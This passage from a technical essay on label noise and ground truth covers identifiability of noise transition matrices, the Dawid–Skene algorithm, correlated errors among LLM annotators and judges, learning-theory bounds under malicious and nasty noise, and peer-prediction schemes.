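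The same problem arises with health costs. Unequal access to care was part of the process that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and a program that predicts lower spending on Black patients than on equally sick White patients has captured that inequality. A causal graph of need, access and cost does not identify need as the target. An insurer setting next year's budget would want to predict cost itself, so cost would not be a proxy.

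A defender of the view can reply that the user's purpose determines which part of the process matters. Cox preferred to start an analysis with a question or a hypothesis. Breiman agreed, and had never worked on a project that began with a heap of data and no objective. The house-number model could serve both a mapmaker who wants the digit and an engineer who is testing the camera and wants to know about the lighting and angle.

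This is a good reply, but if it is right, the process alone doesn't determine the ground truth. People choose a variable, and the world then fixes its value in each case. The claim that people choose the variable is the modest version of constructivism, on which people could have made a dataset differently. The claim that the world fixes its value is close to the true-label view, since once a hospital has chosen pneumonia as the target, the truth about a patient is whether the patient has pneumonia. The process view then becomes a theory of how labels relate to the chosen target, which still provides more than a table of error rates can.

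A purpose can also be too vague to determine which variable to use. The extra-care programme was supposed to go to the patients who would benefit most. That benefit is a causal quantity, the difference between a patient's health with the extra care and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that because it is hard to estimate, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The number of chronic conditions is therefore a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit. A patient with five well-controlled conditions might gain less from a dedicated nurse than one with two neglected ones. In the passage that Healthcare Dive quotes, the researchers also suggest looking for patients with the most medical encounters related to their chronic conditions, because the programme exists to improve how those conditions are managed. Counting conditions and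 counting encounters would select different patients. A good causal model might predict which of them would gain more years of life and which would avoid more hospital stays, but the people who run the programme would still have to decide which outcome counts as the greater benefit.

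## Whether true labels can be recovered from noisy labels alone

Once people have settled on a target, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, they usually have only noisy labels for it. A developer who knows the noise transition matrix T can correct for the noise, but T is usually unknown too. There are fairly clear mathematical answers to whether T or the true labels can be recovered from the noisy labels alone.

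### Three worlds with the same labels

Suppose a dataset contains two types of image, A and B, that anyone can tell apart. An annotator labels 80% of the A images and 20% of the B images "positive". At least three explanations fit these percentages.

| World | A images truly positive | B images truly positive | Labels flipped | Three independent annotators all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed types | 80% | 20% | none | 100% |
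| Pure types, few errors | 100% | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Pure types, many errors | 0% | 100% | 80% | 52% |

A developer classifying a new A image should answer "positive" with 80% confidence if the types are mixed, "positive" with certainty if they are pure and the labels have few errors, and "negative" with certainty if they are pure and the labels have many errors. Collecting more images would only confirm the 80% and the 20%. Infinitely many intermediate cases also fit these percentages. For example, 87.5% of A images and 12.5% of B images could be truly positive, with 10% of labels flipped.

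More annotators help if they err independently, so that one annotator's mistake on an image doesn't make another's more likely. If the types are mixed and the labels are always right, three annotators will always agree. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that all three agree, by being all right or all wrong, is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. The developer can therefore rule out the mixed world by counting disagreements.

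The developer can't tell from the same count whether annotators make few errors or many. If each annotator is wrong 80% of the time, the probability of agreement is 0.2³ + 0.8³, again 0.52. In both cases each annotator independently labels an A image "positive" with probability 0.8, so even a hundred annotators per image would produce the same distribution of labels. To choose between the two cases, the developer has to assume that annotators do better than chance. That is usually reasonable, but it would be false if, say, the form used "1" for "healthy" and everyone read it as "ill".

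### What makes the noise identifiable

Researchers generally count T as identifiable if the data determine it "up to label permutation", so the worlds with 20% and 80% errors count as one solution. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) suggests removing this ambiguity by adding a restriction, such as a noise rate of at most 50%. The remaining conditions concern either the inputs or the number of labels.

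The method Patrini's group used to estimate T requires the inputs to include anchor points. If the developer knows that every A image is truly positive, then the annotator must label positives correctly 80% of the time, and one label per image is enough. The developer can use that rate for other images only if the noise depends solely on the class.

Another option is to assume something about the shape of the classes. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* why some such assumption is necessary, even when noise depends only on the class. They take any solution, mix a small share of the negative class into the definition of the positive class, and adjust the error rates so that the distribution of the recorded data stays the same.

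They then assume that the log of the ratio between the two classes' probability densities is a linear function of chosen features. With two classes and a single feature x, this gives

P(Ỹ = 1|x) = T(0,1) + [T(1,1) − T(0,1)] / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))).

Under the assumed formula, if x varies widely enough, the true probability approaches 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the recorded probability levels off at T(0,1) and T(1,1). A curve that levels off at 20% and 80% would then imply an error rate of 20%. But the true probability could itself level off at 20% and 80% with no labelling errors, and only the assumed formula rules this out.

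With several labels per image, the developer can assume less about the inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that when an input has more than one possible true class, three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify its matrix, T(x). The labels must be independent given the input and the true label, follow the same T(x), and be *informative*. When all K classes are possible, a label is informative if no row of T(x) is a weighted sum of the other rows. With two classes, this only requires annotators to label positives and negatives with different probabilities.

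The proof of sufficiency uses Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent. Three observations of a hidden class identify the model, up to a permutation of the classes, if the Kruskal ranks of their matrices add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of classes. The matrices of three informative labels each have Kruskal rank K, so their ranks add up to 3K, which is at least 2K + 2 whenever there are two or more classes.

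An example shows why two labels per image are not enough. In one world, half the images are positive, and each annotator labels 80% of the positives and 40% of the negatives "positive". In another, 80% of the images are positive, and the figures are 70% and 20%. In both worlds, two independent annotators will both answer "positive" on 40% of images, both answer "negative" on 20% and disagree on the rest. A third annotator makes the worlds distinguishable, because exactly two of the three will answer "positive" on 33.6% of images in the first world and 37.2% in the second. Because this difference is small, it would take about a thousand images to identify the right world 95% of the time.

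The theorem is difficult to apply in practice because it assumes that the developer knows how often each *combination* of three labels occurs for a given input, and three labels on one image give only one combination. Liu and colleagues therefore discuss methods that use labels from similar images. If an image and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same T(x), their recorded labels can be treated as three labels for one image.

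Whether neighbours share a true label depends on how the program measures similarity. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 99% of images met this condition when similarity was measured with a network trained on clean labels, but only around 80% did with a network trained on noisy ones. But the method is meant to work without clean labels. Features learned without labels are a promising alternative. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels moved to the next class, such features reduced the average error in an entry of T from 0.145 to 0.037.

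In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) drop the requirement that labels be informative, but they need more labels per image. They treat an image's labels as draws from a mixture of C distributions, one for each true class. By a known theorem, such mixtures are identifiable if and only if there are at least 2C − 1 draws. That means three labels per image for two classes, 19 for ten, and 1,999 for a thousand.

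The number of labels needed per image is easiest to understand when annotators can give only two answers. Each of the C classes has an unknown rate of "positive" answers, and the class proportions add C − 1 more unknowns, for a total of 2C − 1. N labels per image give N independent equations, so N must be at least 2C − 1 to have as many equations as unknowns.

No number of labels can separate two true classes that annotators label in exactly the same way. With only two classes, this means the labels are uninformative. Collecting 1,999 labels per image would be too expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues generate the extra ones from the labels of similar images. The generated labels can't contain any information that wasn't in those images' labels, so the method works only to the extent that similar images have similar labels.

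### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model for raters with different error rates and a procedure for estimating those rates. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may have recorded an answer but nobody has the true one. Each annotator j has a separate transition matrix θⱼ, in which θⱼ(k,l) is the probability that j records l when the true class is k. The other unknowns are the class proportions πₖ. The algorithm alternates between estimating these parameters, which would only require counting if the true labels were known, and using Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each true label from those estimates.

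1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote. Write pᵢ(k) for the probability that item i belongs to class k, which at this stage is 0 or 1.
2. Estimate the proportions and error rates as if the guess were correct: πₖ is the average of pᵢ(k) over all items, and θⱼ(k,l) = Σ pᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by Σ pᵢ(k) over all items.
3. Use these estimates to update the guess: pᵢ(k) is proportional to πₖ · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, Ỹᵢⱼ), where Ỹᵢⱼ is j's label for item i.
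4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that two careful annotators are each right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, and that half of 1,000 images are positive. On average, all three will agree on 490 images, the careful pair will outvote the careless annotator on 330, and the careful annotators will disagree with each other on 180. The careless annotator is always in the majority on those 180 images because they have the deciding vote. If majority vote were treated as the truth, the careful annotators would each appear to be right 91% of the time and the careless one 67%.

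With these estimates, the algorithm gives the majority answer on the 180 images a probability of only 67%, so the careless annotator gets less credit for giving that answer. The next estimates are 90.1% for the careful annotators and 61.5% for the careless one, and after another round they are 90.0% and 60.3%. The algorithm has nearly found the correct rates without using any true labels.

The algorithm would fit the data equally well with rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, and would reach them if it started from the opposite of the majority vote. Implementations exclude this solution in different ways. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts from random accuracies between 0.5 and 1. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe a software package whose default prior is equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings per class, 60% of them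 correct. They also warn that the original algorithm often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible.

The method can work well on real data. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a modified version to the votes of an AI model that identifies organs from microscope slides of tissue. Without labels, the algorithm found the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle and spleen for oesophagus. The researchers could confirm this only because they knew the true organs.

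People also use the Dawid–Skene algorithm where the data alone could not be enough. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine two language models' classifications of code comments. Two annotators are too few to identify the error rates in general, but the researchers started the algorithm from 400 human labels and added a prior that favoured accurate annotators. The result must depend heavily on both.

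### When ignoring the noise is nearly the best one can do

A developer may care only about predicting the right class and not about T. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, ask how well anyone can do this from noisy labels if errors may depend on the input. Their answer uses a quantity called *relative signal strength*, which compares how clearly the recorded labels and the true labels favour one class. For an input x, it is

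M(x) = min over j of [maxᵢ P(Ỹ = i|x) − P(Ỹ = j|x)] / [maxᵢ P(Y = i|x) − P(Y = j|x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinity. If an image is certainly a 2, and annotators label it 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If annotators most often choose a wrong class, it is zero.

With two classes, the signal strength is the recorded probability's distance from one half divided by the true probability's distance from one half, or zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. For the A and B images, it is 1 if the types are mixed, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if the types are pure and the labels have few errors, and 0 if the types are pure and the labels have many errors. The recorded labels alone therefore don't determine whether the signal is perfect or absent.

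Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some κ on all but a fraction ε of inputs. They prove that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error, above that of the true Bayes classifier, of less than

(K − 1)/K · ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).

Only the second part shrinks with more data. In the worst case, the true and recorded Bayes classifiers disagree throughout the weak region, and the recorded labels there contain no information about which of the K classes is right. A guess will then be wrong with probability (K − 1)/K.

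Empirical risk minimisation that simply ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Suppose a classifier picks class j for an input with signal strength above κ. By the definition of M(x), the extra error this causes on true labels is at most 1/κ times the extra error on recorded labels. On the other inputs, the extra error can't be more than 1. So

extra error on true labels ≤ ε + (1/κ) · extra error on recorded labels,

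and ordinary training with enough data makes the last term small, provided that the class of models includes the recorded Bayes classifier. With ten classes and ε = 10%, the unavoidable extra error is 9 percentage points, and ignoring the noise costs at most 10. With two classes the figures are 5 and 10, so "nearly optimal" can still mean twice the error.

The result is about the worst case for a developer who knows nothing more about the noise, so it doesn't justify ignoring errors whose pattern is known. For example, when annotators label 60% of handwritten 1s as 7s, every 1 has zero signal strength, and a model that ignores the noise will get them all wrong. A developer who knows T can correct this by division.

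Zhu and colleagues also describe when there are no zero-signal inputs. If every input has one certain true class, this happens exactly when each T(x) is *diagonally dominant*, meaning that the true class is always the most likely recorded label. With ten classes, this is possible even if almost 90% of labels are wrong. Diagonal dominance isn't enough when the true class is uncertain. The labelling that misses a third of pneumonia cases is diagonally dominant, but it turns a 60% true probability of pneumonia into a recorded 40%. Noise is harmless for every possible class posterior only if it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes.

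Large neural networks trained on noisy labels tend to overfit them. Zhu and colleagues instead took image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct. On CIFAR-100N, a 100-class dataset with human labelling errors, this was 83.17% accurate, compared with 73.79% for ProMix, the best method on the public leaderboard. It was also more accurate on four of the five versions of CIFAR-10N, but less accurate on the version with the most errors, at 95.71% compared with 96.34%.

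Much of the nine-point lead on CIFAR-100N probably comes from DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains. Zhu and colleagues write that accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the features. The results on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of the labels are wrong, are more instructive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true and recorded Bayes classifiers disagree on at most 4% of its images. If that is right, most of the errors are spread thinly enough that the correct class is still the most common answer. However, they needed the clean labels to make this estimate.

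### Annotators who make the same mistakes

Perfect agreement among three annotators was evidence that the A images were of mixed types and correctly labeled. But if the annotators copied from one another, they would make the same mistakes. The A images could then all be positive, with 20% of the labels wrong, and the data would look exactly the same. Copying violates what *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, that annotators' labels are independent given the true label.

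When only some annotators copy each other, the algorithm can rate them above a more accurate annotator. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer. The pair wins every majority vote, so the algorithm starts with their answers as the truth, and its later updates never change them. It estimates the pair's accuracy at 100%. The good annotator agrees with them on 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 58% of images, and gets an estimated accuracy of 58%. More data would not correct these estimates, only make them more precise.

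Annotators can also make the same mistakes without any contact, for example because a faint infection is hard for everyone to see. This matters more now that developers use language models as annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when several models label the same items, and explains that it does better than majority voting when the models' error patterns differ. However, different models often have similar error patterns.

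*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

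Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models as judges of which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.206. For n judges, they calculate an effective number of independent ones,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

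which is about 3.5 here. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 4.9. Treating all votes as independent also makes differences between systems look too certain. In one category of questions, 28% of the resampled comparisons were statistically significant only because the test made this mistake.

More accurate judges did not have more independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the comparisons, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Combining six frontier models with five small ones raised this effective number to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate than the larger panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

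Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same error. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong, close to the average that Northcutt and colleagues found in well-known test sets. Suppose also that judges are really right 96% of the time and err independently. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their errors would appear correlated at 0.46. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.10 between such a judge and a weak one that is right 68% of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between frontier and small models.

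They tested the effect of wrong reference labels by flipping up to 10% of them, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report this for the panel of small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. There is no evidence that 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and wrong reference labels wouldn't explain why two models choose the same wrong answer from several. Still, the calculation means that nobody can measure how much annotators share errors without labels more reliable than the annotators.

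*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists shared training, unstated conventions, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not distinguish among them.

### The assumption that the labels do not supply

Any method for recovering true labels from noisy labels alone must make assumptions. For any dataset, with any number of labels per image, we can assign true labels arbitrarily and suppose that the labelling process ignores them, producing each combination of recorded labels for each image with exactly the observed probability. This hypothetical process fits the data perfectly, however absurd the true labels are. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) similarly states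 that the transition matrix T(x) is unidentifiable without any constraint.

Every successful method therefore has to rule out such processes in advance, for example by assuming independent annotators, anchor points or a particular shape for the classes. People often have good reasons to believe that annotators worked separately and understood the instructions, but those reasons come from knowing how the labelling was done. There can still be a true label, since the A images are either mostly positive or not, even if we can't tell which from the noisy labels alone.

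Labels can sometimes provide evidence against an assumption. With two classes and three annotators, the Dawid–Skene model has seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible label combinations provide only seven independent numbers, leaving none to check the assumptions. With four annotators, there are nine unknowns and 15 numbers, so a poor fit suggests that something is wrong. But we can't tell from the poor fit whether the annotators share errors or, for example, some images are harder than others. The model also fits perfectly if all four annotators always copy one another, even though they then share every error.

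Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find shared errors. Such a set can distinguish between possibilities that noisy labels alone cannot, however many there are. If the A images are chest X-rays, a hospital could give CT scans to 20 randomly chosen A patients. About 16 would have the disease if the types are mixed, all 20 if the types are pure and labelling errors are few, and none if the types are pure and labelling errors are many. If all 20 had the disease, there would be little doubt that the types are pure, since mixed types would produce that result only about 1% of the time. The hospital would still be assuming that the scans are right.

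## Learning when some labels are chosen by an adversary

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 X-ray films show an early form of pneumonia, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 90 of the early cases still have the right label, and a system can learn to recognise them. But if someone who wants the system to fail chose the errors, all 100 may be on the early cases, and the system will learn to label such films as healthy.

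Hostile errors need not follow any noise transition matrix either. An adversary can mislabel one kind of film this month and another the next, so past error rates are no guide to future ones. Learning theorists therefore assume almost nothing about these errors except how many there are, and work out what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. The "adversary" may also be faulty transmission equipment that can garble data unpredictably, a case Kearns and Li (1993) had in mind in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

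### Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise

The three standard definitions start from PAC learning, in which every input gets its label from a correct rule in a known class. They differ in what the adversary can see and change. In each, η is the share of the data that the adversary controls.

Leslie Valiant defined *malicious noise* in 1985. The adversary gains control of each example independently with probability η, and can then replace both the film and its label with anything, including films that would never occur in practice. In Kearns and Li's version, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the current state of the learner's computation. But it can't choose which examples it corrupts, and it doesn't know which examples are still to come.

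Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced *nasty noise* in 2002. In this model, the adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. It can thus remove the most informative examples.

With *agnostic noise*, the adversary can change only labels and must decide how before the data is drawn. It picks a second rule, which may be partly random, that disagrees with the correct rule on at most a fraction η of inputs. The learner then receives examples labelled by this second rule.

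### Two rules that look alike

Kearns and Li proved that under malicious noise no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

η < ε/(1 + ε).

A learner can guarantee an error of at most 10% only if the adversary controls fewer than 1/11 of the examples, or about 9%. Random label flips are far less harmful. For some classes of rules, Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* gives an efficient method that works at any flip rate below one half.

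A simplified version of Kearns and Li's argument uses two rules that disagree about only one kind of film, which makes up 10% of all films. One rule classifies these films as pneumonia and the other as healthy. Suppose the adversary controls 100 out of 1,100 examples. The other 1,000 include about 100 of the disputed films, all correctly labelled. If the adversary's examples are all disputed films with the opposite label, the dataset contains about 100 disputed films with each label, whichever rule is correct. Whichever label the learner picks for these films, it will be wrong about all of them if the other rule is correct, an error rate of 10%. A larger dataset would have the same tie if the adversary controlled the same share of the examples.

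In general, correctly labeled disputed films make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data, and the adversary's films make up η. The two shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary that controls more than this can leave some of its examples correct. The argument applies to almost any class of rules, since the class only needs two rules that partly overlap.

A learner that tosses a coin for each disputed film will be wrong about half of them in either world, for an error of 5%. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also held for rules that toss coins, but this argument doesn't seem to hold for them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that coin tossing halves the best possible error under malicious noise in general. A learner that tosses coins can therefore guarantee an error of ε up to a noise rate of about 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 17% for ε = 10%. The survey *The Probably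 Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the same limit.

The table shows the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with plenty of data when η is 10%.

| Type of noise | Fixed answers | Coin tosses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty | 20% | 15% |
| Agnostic | 20% | 10% |

The 20% for agnostic noise comes from a similar tie. If the disputed films make up 20% of the total, an adversary that changes 10% of all labels can leave half of the disputed films labeled "pneumonia" and half "healthy". Under nasty noise, a learner that tosses coins can reduce its error from 15% to 10% if it knows how common each kind of film is. Blanc shows that the learner could get this knowledge from a large enough collection of uncorrupted, unlabeled films.

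Tossing a coin is equivalent to reporting a probability of 50%, which fairly describes what the data show about the disputed films but does not reveal which rule is correct.

### Is it worse to lose good examples?

A malicious adversary can only add bad examples to a sample of good ones, whereas a nasty adversary can also remove good ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that the effect of this difference on learners that run in a reasonable time depends on whether the learner must work for every possible distribution of inputs.

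If the learner must cope with every population of films, then any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate. This is because removing films has the same effect as drawing them from a different population.

According to the 2025 paper, the error grows by only about one hundredth of its size. That conflicts with the table, where the best error for fixed answers rises from 11.1% to 20%. Blanc's 2026 paper gives the same result with a larger increase in error, from τ to about τ(1 − η) + η. The η is added because the learner may be wrong about every film the adversary removed. This formula matches the table, where 11.1% becomes 20% and 5.6% becomes 15%.

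If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately despite malicious noise. With nasty noise, however, no efficient learner can reach 51% accuracy, even if the noise rate is a thousand times lower. Some of the labels in this construction encode a secret key, which the learner needs to predict the rest. If a malicious adversary attaches a contradictory label to part of the key, the learner can detect the contradiction and treat that part as unreliable, but a nasty adversary can replace part of the key without creating a contradiction.

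Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are artificial. For learners that ignore contradictory examples, the gap is only about a factor of two in the noise rate. Still, the construction is a reason to keep conflicting labels when cleaning a dataset, since the conflict can be evidence of where someone has interfered.

### When most of the data is untrusted

If half of the data is fake, it may be impossible to tell which half is real. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give the example of fake data that has the same distribution as the real data except for a shifted average. They therefore set the learner an easier task, *list-decodable learning*, which Balcan and colleagues had introduced in 2008. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

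Suppose a clinic wants to know its patients' average blood pressure, but only a quarter of its records are genuine. Fake records that resemble the genuine ones can't shift the average very far, and those that are very different form separate groups. Only about four groups can be as large as the genuine one, so a short list of averages can cover them all. Charikar and colleagues proved a similar result for records with many measurements and for a wide range of learning problems.

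A small trusted set is then enough to identify the right answer on the list. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For instance, suppose the list contains the right labelling rule and 1,000 wrong ones, and each trusted film has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong rule. After 17 films, the probability that any wrong rule remains is below 1%. For a million wrong rules, 27 films are enough.

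Charikar and colleagues also show the reverse. If a learner can succeed with k trusted examples, someone who has none can draw many groups of k examples from the untrusted data and run the learner on each group as if it were trusted. If a quarter of the data is genuine and k = 5, about a thousand groups will probably include one that is entirely genuine. The untrusted data can therefore supply a list of candidates that includes a good one, and the trusted set is needed only to choose among them.

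With the early methods, even the best answer on the list could be quite inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that for data with a bell-shaped distribution, a longer list can include an answer within any chosen distance ε of the true average. If α is the share of the data that is genuine, the logarithm of the list's length grows as log²(1/α)/ε², and no method can do much better. Halving ε raises the length to its fourth power, so 100 candidates become 100 million. It multiplies the number of trusted examples needed by only about 16, and that number doesn't depend on how many measurements each record contains.

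### Keeping track of who labelled what

Developers may be able to do without a trusted set if they know where each label came from. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), a learner that knows the source of each example can reach any desired accuracy with enough data if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. In a single file with no record of sources, a much smaller share of hostile examples can keep the error above a certain level, however much data there is.

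Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, built a defence on this kind of information. They assume that each example has only one label, so the labellers' answers can't be compared directly. Their method has three stages:

1. For each labeller, train a model on that person's labels, along with everyone else's examples without labels. The model predicts how this labeller would have labelled any example.
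2. Use the models to fill in the missing labels, so that every example has a real or predicted label from every labeller. Then combine these into one label per example with an algorithm designed for crowdsourced data.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with a method for ordinary noise, such as DivideMix, since honest labellers also make mistakes.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with ten simulated labellers, and on photographs of house numbers with five. The honest labellers were neural networks with error rates of 8–9%. Three existing methods, including DivideMix alone, broke down as a single hostile labeller supplied a growing share of the data. The new method stayed accurate even when that labeller had supplied 84% of all labels, because each labeller gets only one vote on each example, however many labels it provides.

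When too many labellers were hostile, every method failed, including the new one. Counting labellers helps only if most of them are honest and each account belongs to a different person. It could also penalise a lone expert, because a radiologist who notices a faint infection that all the others miss will give labels that look much like a saboteur's.

### Paying for honesty

Another approach is to give annotators a reason to be honest. If nobody knows the right answers, an employer can only compare a worker's labels with other people's. But paying workers for agreement can reward them for not looking. Suppose that half of the films are positive and that each worker independently sees the right answer 80% of the time. Two honest workers will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of films, while two who always answer "positive" will agree on all of them.

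*Peer prediction* schemes use more careful comparisons. Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, trace the name to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues. In that paper's scheme, a worker who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too. But it is equally stable for everyone to give answers unrelated to what they saw, and this pays better.

Later schemes corrected this. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, base payment on how strongly a worker's reports depend on other people's. For two workers, the measure is

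½ · Σ |P(a, b) − P(a) · P(b)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports a and b. The honest workers in the example give each of the two matching pairs with probability 0.34 and each of the two conflicting pairs with probability 0.16, whereas independent reports would give every pair with probability 0.25. The measure is therefore 0.18. For workers who always answer "positive", it is zero. Workers also can't increase it by altering what they saw at random.

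But if everyone reports the opposite of what they saw, the measure is still 0.18. The same ambiguity prevented the Dawid–Skene model from distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 80%. Liu and Chen designed a scheme that removes this ambiguity. It compares each worker's answer with that of a classifier trained on the other workers' labels. They assume that the employer knows how common each true label is and that workers do better than chance. The workers' reports alone don't establish either assumption.

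Collusion is harder to prevent. If everyone agreed to report whether a film was brighter than average, their answers would match perfectly and the measure would rise to 0.5, even though the labels would have nothing to do with pneumonia. Schoenebeck and colleagues rule this out for paid workers by assuming that each report depends only on what that worker saw. They allow for a hostile group that colludes and doesn't care about payment, and they prove that honesty can remain nearly the best strategy for everyone else. But a theorem they rely on covers hostile groups of at most one worker in 900, though the scheme might tolerate larger groups in practice.

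Schoenebeck and colleagues write that in their setting a ground truth need not "even exist". This is reasonable because the scheme rewards workers for reporting what they saw, correctly or not. If every worker misses a faint infection, they can all earn full payment for a wrong label. One of Liu and Chen's examples is whether people find a restaurant desirable for Valentine's Day, where an honest opinion is all anyone wants.

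### What makes a label corrupt?

In their theory of hostile noise, Kearns and Li measure error against the correct rule rather than the recorded labels, and they stress that they are not asking learners to "fit the noise". If the recorded labels were the ground truth, an adversary could do no harm by changing them, because a model that reproduced every hostile label would be perfectly accurate.

Blanc points out that both standards are used for agnostic noise and give different results. In the tie where disputed films make up 20% of the total, every possible answer disagrees with half of the disputed labels. The error measured against the labels is therefore 10% whichever answer the learner chooses, even though this choice matters most to the patients. Measured against the correct rule, the error is zero for one answer and 20% for the other.

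So these theorems assume a target separate from the labels in the file, but that doesn't prove the target is a fact about patients. They would also hold if the "correct rule" were one radiologist's habits, as in van Rooyen and Williamson's example of the expert and the apprentice.

As with ordinary noise, identifying the target requires something besides the labels. Here that can be a trusted set, an honest majority of sources, or knowledge of how common the true labels are. *Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, 2025) describes a procedure that tests a labeller without reference labels but requires trust in a rubric instead, a list of the criteria that determine the label, which somebody has to supply. The labeller must invent examples similar to the one in question and pass randomly chosen checks on them, which use the rubric. By de Wynter's analysis, a labeller who is bluffing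 passes three rounds only 1.6% of the time.

Charikar and colleagues' guarantee does not support the earlier suggestion that a label is "wrong" only in that it conflicts with a more trusted one. The guarantee requires the trusted examples to come from the real distribution, and it isn't enough for people to trust them. If a hospital chose its rule with 17 films that the adversary had secretly labelled, it could end up with the adversary's rule. The detector would then agree with the hospital's most trusted labels and still miss the early cases of pneumonia.

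## What neural networks learn from wrong labels

The theorems about hostile labels describe what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. When the mistakes are ordinary, neural networks often do much better, and some are right far more often than the labels they learned from. That extra accuracy must come from something other than the individual labels.

Most experiments on how image classifiers learn from wrong labels date from 2016 to 2020 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards. They are still useful because the researchers added the errors themselves and knew which labels were wrong.

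### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. One of these, a small version of Google's Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels, as it had the original ones. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on the original labels and 9.78% on the random ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

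Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer can fit any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each if it has 2n + d parameters. The construction is simple:

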